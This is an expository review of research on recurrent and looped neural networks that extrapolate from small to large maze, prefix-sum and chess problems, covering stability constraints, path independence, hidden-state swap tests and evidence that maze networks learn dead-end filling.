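Schwarzschild and colleagues scored the most confident iteration, which helps a network that finds the right answer and later changes it to a wrong one. Because the 2022 comparisons used this rule only for the older networks, it can't explain the advantage of the newer ones. The averages in the table use the single iteration that was best for the whole test set, which an experimenter can find only by grading the answers. This makes little difference when accuracy stays flat across iterations, but it makes a network look better when its accuracy rises and then collapses.

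Both groups also discarded networks that had not fitted their training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept only string networks with 100 percent training accuracy, because training on strings was unstable. Bansal and colleagues required 99 percent, which removed 6 of the 20 string networks that had progressive loss but no recall, one in five of the maze networks with recall, and about half of the chess networks. Neither group filtered by performance on hard problems, so the filter doesn't select directly for extrapolation. However, the results apply only to networks that had already mastered the small problems.

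A more serious concern is that long strings guided the design of the networks, even though none were in the training data. For strings, Bansal and colleagues chose 400 filters per layer and a training depth of 30 because networks with those settings solved 512-bit strings adequately. The results therefore show that training on 32-bit strings can produce a network that handles 512 bits. They are weaker evidence about how often it would do so if the experimenter had never tested longer strings.

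### Limiting how much each iteration can stretch the hidden state

Recall and progressive loss make extrapolation more likely, but they don't guarantee that the hidden state stays within bounds. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, traced much of the remaining trouble to growth in the hidden state. They trained 30 string networks of the 2022 design with 32 filters per layer and measured the spectral norm of each layer in the block, which is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch an input. Most of the norms were above 1, so the hidden state can grow at every iteration, and a block that works for 30 iterations may produce numbers too large for the computer to represent after several hundred.

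Their remedy uses the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far a function can push two inputs apart. A function c has Lipschitz constant K if, for any two inputs v and w,

‖c(v) − c(w)‖ ≤ K ‖v − w‖

where ‖ ‖ measures distance. If K is below 1, every application brings the two closer, and after m applications their distance is at most Kᵐ times what it was. A classical result, the Banach fixed-point theorem, then guarantees that repeated application leads to a single fixed point from any starting state. Bear and colleagues built a block with this property. They divided the weights of each convolutional layer by its spectral norm plus a small constant, and where the old block added a layer's output to its input, theirs took a weighted average of the two. The recall layer needs no such limit, because it adds the same amount to both states and leaves their distance unchanged.

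K has to be only slightly below 1, because a block that settles too quickly can't carry information far enough to solve a large problem. Suppose the influence of the first bit in a long string takes 100 iterations to reach the last bit. If K is 0.9, as little as 0.9¹⁰⁰ of that influence could remain, or about 1 part in 38,000, while about 90 percent could remain if K is 0.999.

Bear and colleagues trained 30 networks of each design on 32-bit strings, all with 32 filters per layer, and tested them on 512-bit strings. Only 2 of the 30 networks of the 2022 design exceeded 90 percent, compared with 28 of the 30 networks with the constraint. The 2022 design's earlier success, with 400 filters per layer, therefore depended heavily on width. Changing the activation function, the simple operation applied to each layer's output, also appeared to improve extrapolation in the unconstrained networks,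 though this test had only five runs.

The guarantee is only that the hidden state will settle, and it can settle on a wrong answer. When Bear and colleagues trained constrained networks on 9 × 9 mazes, the networks often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so the researchers trained them on 17 × 17 mazes and tested them on 33 × 33 mazes instead. On chess, the constrained networks did about as well as the 2022 design and had the same upper limit on performance.

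Bear and colleagues also tried the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They trained the network on 15 cities with 45 iterations and tested it on 30 cities with 120 iterations. When distances were the same in both directions, the network's tours for 30 cities were less than half as long as random ones. But a simple method that always goes to the nearest unvisited city did better. The network's tours were 40 percent longer than that method's for 15 cities and 72 percent longer for 30. Counting only exactly correct answers would hide the network's partial success. It had learned something that still worked on larger problems, though less well as they grew, and Bear and colleagues say they do not fully understand what it does.

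### NeuralSolver and a repeat of the 2022 experiments

*NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) replaces the block with a convolutional version of a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent unit with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much new material to add. The block receives the original problem at every iteration, as with recall, but is trained without progressive loss. All ten networks trained on 32-bit strings solved every 512-bit string in the test set, and all ten trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved every 59 × 59 test maze. On harder chess puzzles, NeuralSolver networks averaged 84.3 percent. The maze network has 53,000 weights, about a fifteenth as many as the 2022 design.

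The same study repeated the 2022 experiments with ten random seeds (the random numbers that set a network's initial weights). The string result was replicated, with networks solving 99.8 percent of 512-bit strings when trained without progressive loss and 100 percent when trained with it. On 59 × 59 mazes, the averages were 87 percent without progressive loss and 91 percent with it, with standard deviations of 28 and 27 points. The 91 percent average and its large spread are consistent with nine networks scoring near 100 percent and one near 13. Bansal and colleagues reported 97 percent with a spread below one point, but only after removing networks that had not fitted the training mazes, which might have excluded such an outlier. Most runs of the 2022 design apparently learn a method that scales to 59 × 59 mazes, but an occasional run does not.

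Esteves and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with walls one pixel thick instead of two. The mazes were otherwise the same kind, but the 2022 design solved only 47 percent of the large ones without progressive loss and 43 percent with it, with standard deviations above 37 percentage points. NeuralSolver solved 99.97 percent. Whether the 2022 design learns something from small mazes that also works on large ones therefore depends partly on how the mazes are drawn.

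NeuralSolver needed little variety in its training data. It still extrapolated when Esteves and colleagues trained it on 8-bit strings, of which only 256 exist, or on maze images 16 pixels wide. A maze of that size has nine junctions, which can form 192 different spanning trees. With 72 ways to place the two ends, that makes at most 13,824 different mazes. Even a small network could store a good part of such a set, so a perfect score on mazes of the training size would be almost no evidence against memorization. The evidence comes from NeuralSolver's success on much larger mazes.

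Another of their tasks asks only for the next step toward the exit of a maze. On small mazes, NeuralSolver, the 2022 design and a feed-forward network all scored 100 percent on new examples. On mazes 129 pixels wide, NeuralSolver still scored 100 percent, while the 2022 design scored 74 percent and the feed-forward network 72 percent. The recurrence of the 2022 design therefore gave it almost no advantage over the feed-forward network on this task. NeuralSolver's score fell to 76 percent when Esteves and colleagues removed layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside the block.

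### Repeated transformer blocks

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports similar limitations in looped transformers, which repeat a transformer block instead of a convolutional one. Extra iterations at test time let these models solve problems with more reasoning steps than any in training, but only if they had been trained with more than four iterations. Running them for too long again led to overthinking.

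Here too, a small change to how the state carries over can determine whether a network extrapolates. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that plain looped transformers got no answers entirely right on problems of depth 60, although they fitted the shallower problems in training. When each repeat kept only 90 percent of the old state, every training run of one model extrapolated to depth 60. The study also addresses the concern about selection. A plain network scored zero when the saved copy to test was chosen by its accuracy on familiar problems rather than at an unseen depth.

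*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies progressive loss in networks trained to follow a Mealy machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and looks up its next state and its output in a table. A running sum modulo two is a simple case with two states. The machines in the paper have four, six or eight states, and the network receives the table along with the symbols. Models that had learned to answer 32-symbol problems at iteration 32 got all of them right at that iteration, 61 percent one iteration later and 22 percent at iteration 64. They had computed the answer and then lost it, so a low score late in a run does not show that the computation failed.

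Progressive loss stops each training run at a random iteration and backpropagates errors only as far back as iteration n. In the models Zhou and colleagues tested, random stopping helped, but truncating backpropagation did harm. They compared a version with both features to one that stopped at the same random points but backpropagated errors through the whole run. All three networks trained with full backpropagation learned the task and still got 98 percent of answers right at iteration 64. Of the three trained with truncated backpropagation, two never exceeded 60 percent, and the third reached 100 percent but fell to 27 percent by iteration 96.

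This appears to conflict with the string experiment of Bansal and colleagues, where fixing n at 0 lowered accuracy, although it also keeps the random stopping point and removes the cut. The two studies used different architectures, and one measured success on longer strings while the other measured whether networks kept an answer on strings of the training length. Zhou and colleagues also stress that their experiment is an adaptation, not a reproduction. It therefore remains unclear why progressive loss works in the convolutional networks. There is some independent evidence that it can prevent overthinking in them. Zhou and colleagues also tested a publicly released maze network trained for that purpose on 32 mazes, and it never lost a correct solution after finding it.

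### Larger problems and longer computations

Testing on larger mazes or longer strings increases both the size of the input and the number of steps a solution needs. A network can fail because it can't handle the larger input, even if it could carry out more steps. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* separates the two by keeping the input the same size and increasing the number of steps needed, for instance by leaving more cells of a 9 × 9 Sudoku blank. In one family of graph problems, networks that did well on the graph sizes they were trained on solved none of the problems on larger graphs, but some handled problems that needed more steps on graphs of the original size.

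The study's main network design solved 19 percent of Sudokus with more blanks than any in training when it ran for 16 iterations, as in training, and 34 percent when it ran for longer. Input size can't explain the gain, because the grid is always the same size. The 34 percent includes any valid completion of the grid, and Sudokus with so many blanks usually have several. Only about 6 percent of the answers matched the solution the experimenters had used to make the puzzle.

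## Disturbing the hidden state and the input during a run

A depth curve shows how a network behaves when undisturbed. The curve can be the same for a network that keeps computing its answer from the problem and for one that computed it long ago and is only preserving it. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the hidden state or the problem in the middle of a run and observing what the network does next. Bansal and colleagues did this to maze and string networks with and without recall, which feeds the original problem into every iteration.

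### Damaging the hidden state

Three tests disturbed the hidden state of maze networks. The first added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one after the first iteration, the second replaced the whole state with zeros at that point, and the third let the network run for 50 iterations and then replaced its state with one from a different maze. The table gives the average number of iterations that representative networks took to solve 13 × 13 mazes, with their best accuracy in parentheses.

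| Design | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | State from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 design | 27.7 (87%) | none solved | none solved | none solved |
| Progressive loss only | 16.9 (95%) | none solved | none solved | none solved |
| Recall only | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Recall and progressive loss | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

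The failures without recall are little evidence of how those networks solve mazes, because setting the hidden state to zero also erases their only record of the maze. Noise leaves some trace of it, so a more robust network might have recovered, but a network can have a sound procedure for solving the maze even if noise easily corrupts its record of it.

The network with recall and progressive loss needed less than half an extra iteration when its hidden state was replaced with zeros. The first hidden state, which the encoder produces, therefore contributes almost nothing to its solution. The network with recall alone needed about 11 extra iterations, so it depended more on that first state.

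Bansal and colleagues also replaced the hidden state with zeros after 50 iterations, when the maze was already solved, and networks with recall solved it again. The block can't have been preserving a finished answer, because the zeros had erased it. The test is weaker evidence against a procedure tied to iteration numbers. The block isn't given the iteration number, so any count has to be in the hidden state. The zeros would erase that count too, and the network might have restarted its schedule.

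### Maze A with the hidden state of maze B

The swap is a better test of that possibility. The input is still maze A, but the hidden state comes from 50 iterations on maze B. If that state contained a count of iterations, the count would be well past the 30 used in training, and a network following a schedule should have no steps left. Networks with recall still found the route through maze A in 97 to 100 percent of cases. Neither training loss involved pairing one maze with another maze's hidden state, so the networks had not been trained to recover from the swap.

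The swap is also evidence against the idea that extra iterations only make the output look more like a typical answer. A finished route through maze B is already an unbroken line without stubs, so a block that only tidied lines would have left it unchanged. A tidying process that took the walls of maze A into account could explain the result, but it would have to erase most of the old line and draw a new one in the right place, which is most of what solving a maze involves.

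The network with both remedies took more iterations to solve a maze when it started from another maze's solution (28.8) than when it started from zeros (22.5). The 28.8 must be counted from the swap, since it is below 50. A plausible reason for the extra iterations is that the network has to remove the old route as well as find the new one.

In a gentler test, Bansal and colleagues left the hidden state alone and moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start after 50 iterations. Networks with recall corrected their answers within a few iterations, so the block still responds to the input after it has solved the maze. This is weaker evidence than the swap about how the network finds the route, because the new route is the old one without its last piece. A block that only tidied up lines would also erase the leftover stub.

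### Flipping one bit

Running sums allow a more exact prediction, because flipping an input bit flips every output bit from that position onward. In a 48-bit string, flipping the first bit makes all 48 output bits wrong, and flipping bit 40 makes nine wrong.

Bansal and colleagues let networks solve 48-bit strings, flipped one input bit after 50 iterations, and counted the iterations until the output was correct again. In networks with recall, the recovery time fell linearly as the position of the flipped bit moved toward the end of the string.

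We would expect this if the network worked from left to right. Suppose it repeatedly sets each output bit to the sum, modulo two, of the output bit on its left and the input bit at its own position. After input bit i flips, the output bits to its left are still correct, and the correction moves rightward from bit i at a constant speed. The recovery time is then proportional to the number of output bits that have to change.

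This is stronger evidence than a rising depth curve, because many explanations predict that accuracy will rise with more iterations and fewer predict this result. Here the string length, the weights and the number of iterations before the flip are all fixed, and only the amount of outdated work varies. A procedure that started over from the first bit after any change would take equally long wherever the flip was, and so would one that retrieved a stored answer. Guessing repeatedly until one guess was right would not produce a straight line either.

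However, the network's limited reach per iteration would also produce a straight line. The flipped bit enters through the recall layer, so after m further iterations it can affect outputs at most 5m + 3 positions away, if that layer's filters are three positions wide. The network therefore needs at least nine iterations to correct the last output bit after a flip at bit 1, five after a flip at bit 24 and one after a flip at bit 40. This minimum also falls almost linearly. If the measured times lay close to it, the architecture would account for nearly all of the slope.

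But the architecture sets only a lower limit on recovery time. Its limited reach forces slow recovery from early flips, though it can't explain why the network recovers quickly from late ones. The quick recoveries show that the network reuses the part of its answer that is still valid.

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed the limit on reach by using looped transformers, in which a position can draw on distant positions within a single iteration. They trained the models to compute running products of permutations (reorderings of a few objects). The models still learned to work through the sequence from left to right at a constant speed set by training. Models trained with one iteration per symbol advanced one position per iteration, and models trained with half as many iterations advanced two. A network can therefore learn a steady sweep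 even when its architecture doesn't force one. Zhang and colleagues add that the short filters in convolutional networks do force one, so the slope of the bit-flip line remains ambiguous.

### Changing one position at a time

Replacing the entire hidden state can't show which part of it matters. Overwriting a stored running total would be more precise, and Zhou and colleagues came close to doing this. They gave their looped transformers pairs of inputs whose first eight symbols left a Mealy machine in different states and whose remaining symbols were identical. At iteration 8, they copied the hidden vector at position 8 from the first run into the second. If that vector carries the machine's state, the second run should continue exactly as the first did.

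In all ten models, and for all 237 pairs where the copied state should make a difference, every state and output from position 9 to position 32 matched the run that supplied the vector. This is direct evidence that one identifiable part of the hidden state drives the later steps, although it doesn't show how the vector represents the machine's state. Timing also mattered in models trained to keep all their answers. A vector copied at the right iteration redirected the next answer in 95 percent of cases, but the same vector inserted four iterations late never did.

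Zhou and colleagues also tested the maze network that Bansal and colleagues had released. When they froze each pixel's hidden vector at the iteration when the pixel's output last changed, the network solved none of 32 mazes. When they froze each vector two iterations later, the network solved 28, and with a delay of four iterations it solved all 32. So a pixel that already shows the right answer is still taking part in the computation, and the visible output does not reliably show which parts of the maze the network has finished processing.

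A step-by-step procedure doesn't have to recover from damage. Zhang and colleagues compared four models that all sweep through the sequence in the same way, and replaced the hidden state at single positions the sweep had already passed. In three of the models, the damage there was nearly total and permanent, while the fourth repaired it within one iteration. When they spliced in states from a run on another input, the model that could repair damage returned to the answers for its own input, and a model that couldn't kept the answers for the other input. A network that fails a swap test may therefore still have learned an algorithm.

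### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, turned the swap into a measurement and used it to compare many networks. They worked with equilibrium models, networks whose answer comes from a hidden state z* that one more application of the block leaves unchanged:

z* = f(x, z*)

Here f is the block and x is the problem, which the block receives at every application, as with recall. One way to find z* is to apply the block repeatedly. A general equation solver may find it in fewer steps.

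A network is path independent on a problem if it reaches the same state, or the same repeating cycle of states, from any initial hidden state. Anil and colleagues illustrate this with two rules for updating a single number. Repeatedly applying "add 1" gives a result that always depends on the starting number and the number of steps, while repeatedly applying "add 1, then halve" converges to 1 from any starting number. A network without recall can't be both path independent and useful, because its initial hidden state is its only source of information about the problem.

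Anil and colleagues' measure, the asymptotic alignment score, can be computed from two problems. The network runs on each problem from its usual start until it settles, then runs on each again from the other's final state. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new final states of each problem, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. In practice, they averaged over more than two problems.

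One test used an optimizer to search for starting states that would make the network fail, to check that a high score didn't depend on lucky starting points. A maze network with a score of 0.32 solved 87 percent of 13 × 13 mazes from its usual start and none from the states the optimizer found. A network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze in both conditions. On 64-bit strings, a low-scoring network fell from 67 percent to zero, while a high-scoring one stayed at 100 percent. The comparison somewhat favored the high-scoring networks, which had up to 500 iterations in which to recover, while the low-scoring ones ran for at most 11 or 12, where their accuracy was highest.

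### Correlation and cause

Across networks that computed running sums or solved mazes, Anil and colleagues found that the score correlated strongly with accuracy after long runs on a mixture of familiar and harder problems. Path-independent networks improved or stayed level with more iterations, while path-dependent ones often got worse. The same pattern appeared in three other tasks, including recognizing blurred digits.

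This correlation alone doesn't show that path independence helps. The networks differed in training depth, learning rate and other settings, and longer training could make a network both more accurate and more path independent without either causing the other. Zhang and colleagues removed most of these differences by comparing 16 networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. The path-independence score was never the best predictor of success on longer sequences. Its rank correlation was 0.31 and 0.21 on two tasks and −0.66 on a third. A better predictor was whether the sweep reached the end of training-length sequences in the allotted iterations, with correlations of 0.83, 0.58 and 0.90. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Zhang and colleagues used transformers and measured the score only at training lengths. Still, their results suggest that part of the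 original correlation came from differences between recipes.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* points out that a network can settle perfectly and give the same output for every input. Such a network would get a perfect score for path independence without solving the task, which makes a negative correlation less strange.

Anil and colleagues also ran experiments that bear on cause. They retrained 12 string networks under three changes, keeping the other settings the same:

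- In one version, half of the training examples started from random hidden states and the rest from zeros.
- In another, the number of iterations varied at random during training.
- In the third, a penalty pushed apart the final states that the network reached from different starts on the same problem.

The first two changes raised both the alignment score and accuracy, on training-length and longer strings. The penalty lowered both measures. Some networks trained with random starts and only six iterations did poorly after six iterations but got every training-length string right when run for longer.

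These results show that the changes in training caused the changes in accuracy, but not quite that path independence was the reason. Varying the number of iterations also makes a network less likely to count them, as progressive loss does, and that could improve accuracy on long strings by itself. The penalty adds a second training objective that may interfere with learning the first. However, the penalized networks stayed on the same trend line between score and accuracy as the others, as one would expect if path independence were responsible. This makes the causal explanation more likely than the correlation alone does. This part of the study covered only running sums.

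### Recomputing an answer that may be wrong

The swap and the late erasure show that maze networks with recall compute their answers from the current maze, regardless of what they worked out earlier. They also put some limits on what the procedure could be. Dead-end filling, for example, blocks dead-end cells one after another until only the route is left. A literal version never reopens a cell, so if it started from the blocked cells of maze B, it would usually leave part of maze A's route blocked. The networks do find that route, so if they use something like dead-end filling, they must also have a way to reopen cells.

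Many procedures remain possible, including some that work only on mazes like those in training. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested a maze network from Bansal and colleagues and one from Anil and colleagues. Both often failed when the mazes contained loops, and more iterations didn't help.

On running sums, Anil and colleagues found that a network's answer to a particular string was more likely to be right if different starting states led to the same final state. They therefore propose using their measure of this agreement to check answers when the correct ones aren't known. The check can detect a run that diverges or depends on where it began, but it misses a rule that doesn't fit the problem if the network applies it consistently, because the network will reach the same wrong answer from every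 start.

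## Changing the mazes in ways other than size

A network can compute its answer from the current maze and still depend on a rule that holds only for mazes like those in training. Larger mazes can't expose such a rule, so Knutson and colleagues (October 2024, revised 2025) changed where the route starts and whether the maze contains loops. The failures on mazes with loops suggest that the networks use dead-end filling.

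### Dead-end filling by hand

Dead-end filling blocks cells that can't be on a route instead of searching for a route, and the cells left open are the answer. A dead end is an open cell with exactly one open neighbor. In each round, the procedure blocks every dead end except the two ends of the route, and it stops when there are none left to block.

In this maze of nine junctions, the lines are open passages:

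```
A---B---C
    |
D---E   F
    |   |
G---H---I
```

Suppose the route runs from A to G. In round one, C, D and F have one open neighbor each, so the procedure blocks them. That leaves cell I with only one open neighbor, H, so the procedure blocks cell I in round two. In round three, there are no more cells to block. The cells still open are A, B, E, H and G, and they form the route.

This works in any maze without loops. A cell in the middle of the route has two neighbors on the route, so it never becomes a dead end. If any cells off the route are still open, the one farthest from the route has only one open neighbor, and the next round blocks it. The procedure therefore continues until only the route is left. The number of rounds equals the depth of the deepest side branch (two here, through I to F). Larger mazes tend to have deeper branches, so they tend to need more rounds.

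If we open the wall between E and F, round one blocks C and D, but F still has two open neighbors, E and I, and I has F and H. The procedure stops with seven cells open, which form the shortest route, A–B–E–H–G, and a detour from E to H through F and I. Every cell on a loop has two neighbors on the loop, so dead-end filling can never remove a loop, even one far from the route. It therefore fails on every maze that contains a loop, always by leaving the loop's cells open.

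### Larger mazes, other starts and added loops

Knutson and colleagues tested two trained networks, one from Bansal and colleagues and one equilibrium model from Anil and colleagues. Each has about 780,000 weights, and both learned from the same 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9. Knutson and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was a valid route of the shortest possible length.

Knutson and colleagues began with size, using 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. With 3,000 iterations, the network of Bansal and colleagues solved all of them. The equilibrium model did nearly as well up to 59 × 59 and worse beyond that, and its accuracy was the same after 3,000 iterations as after 1,000. Its scores also depended on a memory limit in the equation solver that finds its final state. With what appears to have been the original limit, it failed on every 49 × 49 maze, so Knutson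 and colleagues raised the limit from 40 to 1,000.

Knutson and colleagues next changed where the mazes start. According to them, the start of a training maze always lies at a dead end, with exactly one open neighbor, although Schwarzschild describes both ends as randomly chosen cells. When they allowed any cell as the start, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for Bansal and colleagues' network and from 1.00 to 0.94 for the equilibrium model. Some of the new starts were still dead ends, so the first network must have failed on more than 28 percent of the others. Accuracy fell further with each additional open neighbor. The share of failures stayed roughly the same as the mazes grew, and extra iterations didn't reduce it.

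To add loops, Knutson and colleagues generated a maze with a single route between any two points, then opened each remaining wall between neighboring junctions with a fixed probability, called the percolation value. A 9 × 9 maze has 40 possible passages. The single-route maze uses 24 and leaves 16 walls, and each wall that is opened creates a loop.

Both networks lost accuracy rapidly as the percolation value rose above zero. Running the network of Bansal and colleagues beyond 30 iterations did not change its answers, so its errors were not caused by too few iterations. Dead-end filling would also have lost accuracy quickly, because it fails whenever any wall opens. Its accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes is (1 − p)¹⁶ at percolation value p, or about 19 percent when p is 0.1.

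### The same wrong answers

Knutson and colleagues noticed that the failed answers from Bansal and colleagues' network still contained loops, with both ways around marked. They wrote a program for dead-end filling and ran it and the network on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values. The two outputs, right or wrong, were identical on 98.8 percent of the mazes.

The mazes with loops provide most of the evidence in this result, because different methods can give different answers on them. The network returned a closed ring, which neither breadth-first nor depth-first search would do.

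The rings are also evidence that extra iterations don't just make an output look more like a familiar answer. A block that pushed its output toward the unbroken lines seen in training would have broken each ring somewhere. Instead, the network settled on pictures unlike any it had been trained to produce, and dead-end filling predicts them almost exactly.

The equilibrium model's answers rarely matched those of dead-end filling exactly. They often looked like dead-end filling's output with some segments missing, especially in large mazes and mazes with many loops. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the model approximates dead-end filling less well. They may be right, but a resemblance judged by eye is much weaker evidence than 98.8 percent exact agreement.

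### From matching answers to matching steps

Identical answers show that the network emulates dead-end filling, but not that it takes the same steps. According to Knutson and colleagues, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that this network also agrees with dead-end filling from one iteration to the next.

*A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* reports a small experiment on the same question, from work in February 2023 at FAR AI, an AI safety research organization. The experimenter trained a network of the 2022 design on 9 × 9 mazes, ran it on one 33 × 33 maze and plotted its output over 40 iterations. The plots suggested the following rule:

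- Paint the two ends of the route positive and all dead ends negative.
- Let the paint spread along the passages.
- At an intersection, wait until paint has arrived through all but one of the passages. Continue with positive paint if any of it was positive, and with negative paint otherwise.

In the nine-junction maze, negative paint spreads from F to I and on to H, where it meets positive paint from G. H therefore turns positive, and so does E, which receives positive paint from H and negative from D. The intersections can't all wait forever, because a maze without loops always has an intersection where at most one passage is still unpainted. The experimenter learned only afterward, from an encyclopedia article on maze solving, that this procedure is called dead-end filling, so the interpretation did not come from looking for it.

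Esteves and colleagues saw something similar in NeuralSolver, which has a different recurrent block and was trained without progressive loss. For the task of predicting only the next move toward the exit, they plotted which parts of the hidden state were still changing at each iteration. The changes seemed to start at the dead ends and close in on the route. The networks differ, but the mazes in both cases have no loops, which suggests that this kind of maze favors the procedure across designs.

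Both interpretations are based on pictures of a few runs. A stricter test would compute, for thousands of mazes, the round in which dead-end filling blocks each cell and compare it with the iteration at which the network's output for that cell settles. Even a close match would not show whether the network uses those intermediate results.

### Why the start cell is a puzzle

Dead-end filling still works when the start has several neighbors. If the route in the nine-junction maze runs from B to G, the procedure blocks A, C, D and F in round one and I in round two, leaving B, E, H and G. The network of Bansal and colleagues failed on more than a quarter of the mazes with unrestricted starts, so it does not compute exactly dead-end filling. The 98.8 percent agreement was measured on mazes whose start is a dead end.

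One possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that the networks learned a shortcut at the start. In every training maze, the green start square has exactly one open neighbor, which is always on the route. A network could learn to mark any open cell next to the green square. This shortcut would work in all training mazes and in larger ones with the same kind of start, but it would fail when a side branch begins at the start. The painting rule has a similar weakness, because positive paint would flow from the start into every branch beside it.

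Some of the failures fit this explanation. The examples that Knutson and colleagues show often have mistakes in or right next to the start cell. Such a local mistake would also be about equally likely in small and large mazes, as they found. But other failed answers lacked large parts of the route, which a mistake confined to the start wouldn't explain. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the failures.

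The equilibrium model learned from the same mazes and lost only six points, so training on data that does not penalize the weakness does not produce it in every network.

### Retraining with some loops

If the networks fail on loops because they never saw any, training on a few should help. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks of the 2022 design, along with a simpler equilibrium model and a 30-layer feed-forward network. The training mazes were all 9 × 9, and the percolation value ranged from 0 to 0.99. They tested the networks on 1,000 mazes for each combination of maze size and percolation value.

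Raising the training value from 0 to 0.01 greatly increased overall accuracy, especially for the 2022 design. At 0.01, only about 15 percent of the training mazes contain a loop, since the chance that all 16 walls stay closed is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 percent. Knutson and colleagues interpret the increase as a possible sign that the network had switched to a class of algorithm that can handle loops.

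Networks trained on more varied mazes were worse at extrapolating to larger ones. A network of the 2022 design trained on mazes without loops solved the larger loop-free test mazes perfectly. When the training mazes had loops, accuracy dropped as the test mazes differed more from them in size or percolation value. The answers were also less consistent, and Knutson and colleagues could not match them to any known procedure. They hesitate to call any of these networks algorithmic.

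Part of the drop with size may come from the loops. At a percolation value of 0.1, a 9 × 9 maze has 1.6 extra openings in its walls on average, while a 29 × 29 maze has almost 20. A larger maze at the same setting is therefore harder both because it is bigger and because it has more loops.

Loops also make the task harder. The network has to compare the lengths of alternative routes, which may differ by only a few cells in a large maze, whereas in a maze without loops it only has to identify the cells that lead nowhere. Small mazes provide little practice at this comparison, and a network can do well on them with approximate rules about short loops. More varied training data ruled out dead-end filling but didn't ensure that the network learned a general shortest-route algorithm instead.

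The retraining results also make size tests harder to interpret as evidence. The networks that looked most algorithmic on larger loop-free mazes had the narrower rule, and they fail on almost every maze with loops.

### A repeated local rule is an algorithm

Researchers often ask whether a network has learned an algorithm or a heuristic. In *Understanding Mesa-Optimization Using Toy Models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues define heuristics as shortcuts learned in training and contrast them with search, which explicitly considers possible future steps. They accept that some methods fall between the two. They planned to test transformers on mazes with loops, because a model that has learned to search should cope better with changed mazes than one that relies on shortcuts.

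Dead-end filling fits neither description well. It consists of one rule about a cell and its neighbors, as simple as any rule of thumb. But repeating that rule until nothing changes is an algorithm: it has a definite stopping point and a proof of correctness, and it works on mazes of any size. The proof assumes that the maze has no loops, but the proof for binary search similarly assumes a sorted list, and failing on unsorted lists doesn't make binary search a heuristic.

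Literal dead-end filling could not reliably recover from the hidden state of another maze, as the networks of Bansal and colleagues did, but a slightly richer local rule could. Suppose that each cell stores one bit for each open neighbor, and that every iteration recomputes all the bits from the maze:

- The bit for a neighbor is 1 if that neighbor is an end of the route, or if the neighbor has a 1 for any of its other neighbors. Otherwise it is 0.
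- The output marks a cell if it is an end of the route or has at least two 1s.

On the route from A to G, cell E has a 1 for B, a 1 for H and a 0 for D, so the output marks it. Cell I has a 1 for H and a 0 for F, so it stays unmarked. A dead end has no other neighbors, so the bit that points toward it is correct after one iteration. Correct values spread inward from there whatever the initial bits were, so the rule can start from any hidden state. It gives the same final output as dead-end filling, including in mazes with rings. There is no evidence that the network uses these bits, but the rule shows that recovery from a swapped state is compatible with agreement with dead-end filling, and the hidden state has ample room for four bits per cell.

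So the depth curves and the rings support the claim that training produced an algorithm, with some defect near the start, but not that it produced a general maze solver. Knutson and colleagues answer their question with "partially", in part because they require a learned algorithm to be correct as well as interpretable and scalable.

*A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* says its network is technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any two points, but that its range of goals is too narrow to tell us much about more capable optimizers. Even that label is doubtful under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because dead-end filling never searches through candidate routes.

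### Goal misgeneralization, or an unfair test?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Here the intended goal is to mark the shortest route, and the learned one would be to mark every cell that isn't part of a dead-end branch. Both goals have the same answer on every training maze. Knutson and colleagues speculate that the networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data.

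In mazes with loops, the network kept removing dead-end branches accurately, as dead-end filling does. A network that had broken down would make scattered errors, so a different goal explains this behaviour better than a loss of competence does. The failures with changed starts look more like an ordinary loss of competence, because no known alternative goal would explain them. "Goal" is a loose term here, because the network may have no internal representation of one.

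One could object that a network should not be expected to solve a type of problem it never saw, and Knutson and colleagues call the failures on loops "perhaps unsurprising" for this reason. The training data makes this objection stronger. Each training maze had only one route, so nothing in the data indicated that the network should mark only the shortest when there were several. Marking all of them is a reasonable way to extend the examples.

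This is a good reason not to count the failures against the network, but they are still informative. Many rules are consistent with the training data, and the loop test helps identify which one a network has learned. A precise wrong answer is more useful for this than a right one. The data did allow other rules, since the simpler equilibrium model, trained entirely without loops, solved mazes with loops better than the other networks did and sometimes chose a single valid route.

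The objection is weaker against the start test, because a maze with a different start still has exactly one route and the task is as well defined as before. The network was not trained on such starts, but it was not trained on 99 × 99 mazes either, and it solved all of those.

### Networks that fitted every step

Deep thinking networks can learn dead-end filling because their training grades only the answer. Supervising every step might prevent this. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tests this idea on breadth-first search in graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. The training data include the set of nodes reached so far at each step of the search. The training graphs have at most 16 nodes, and in 99 percent of them the search finishes within five steps.

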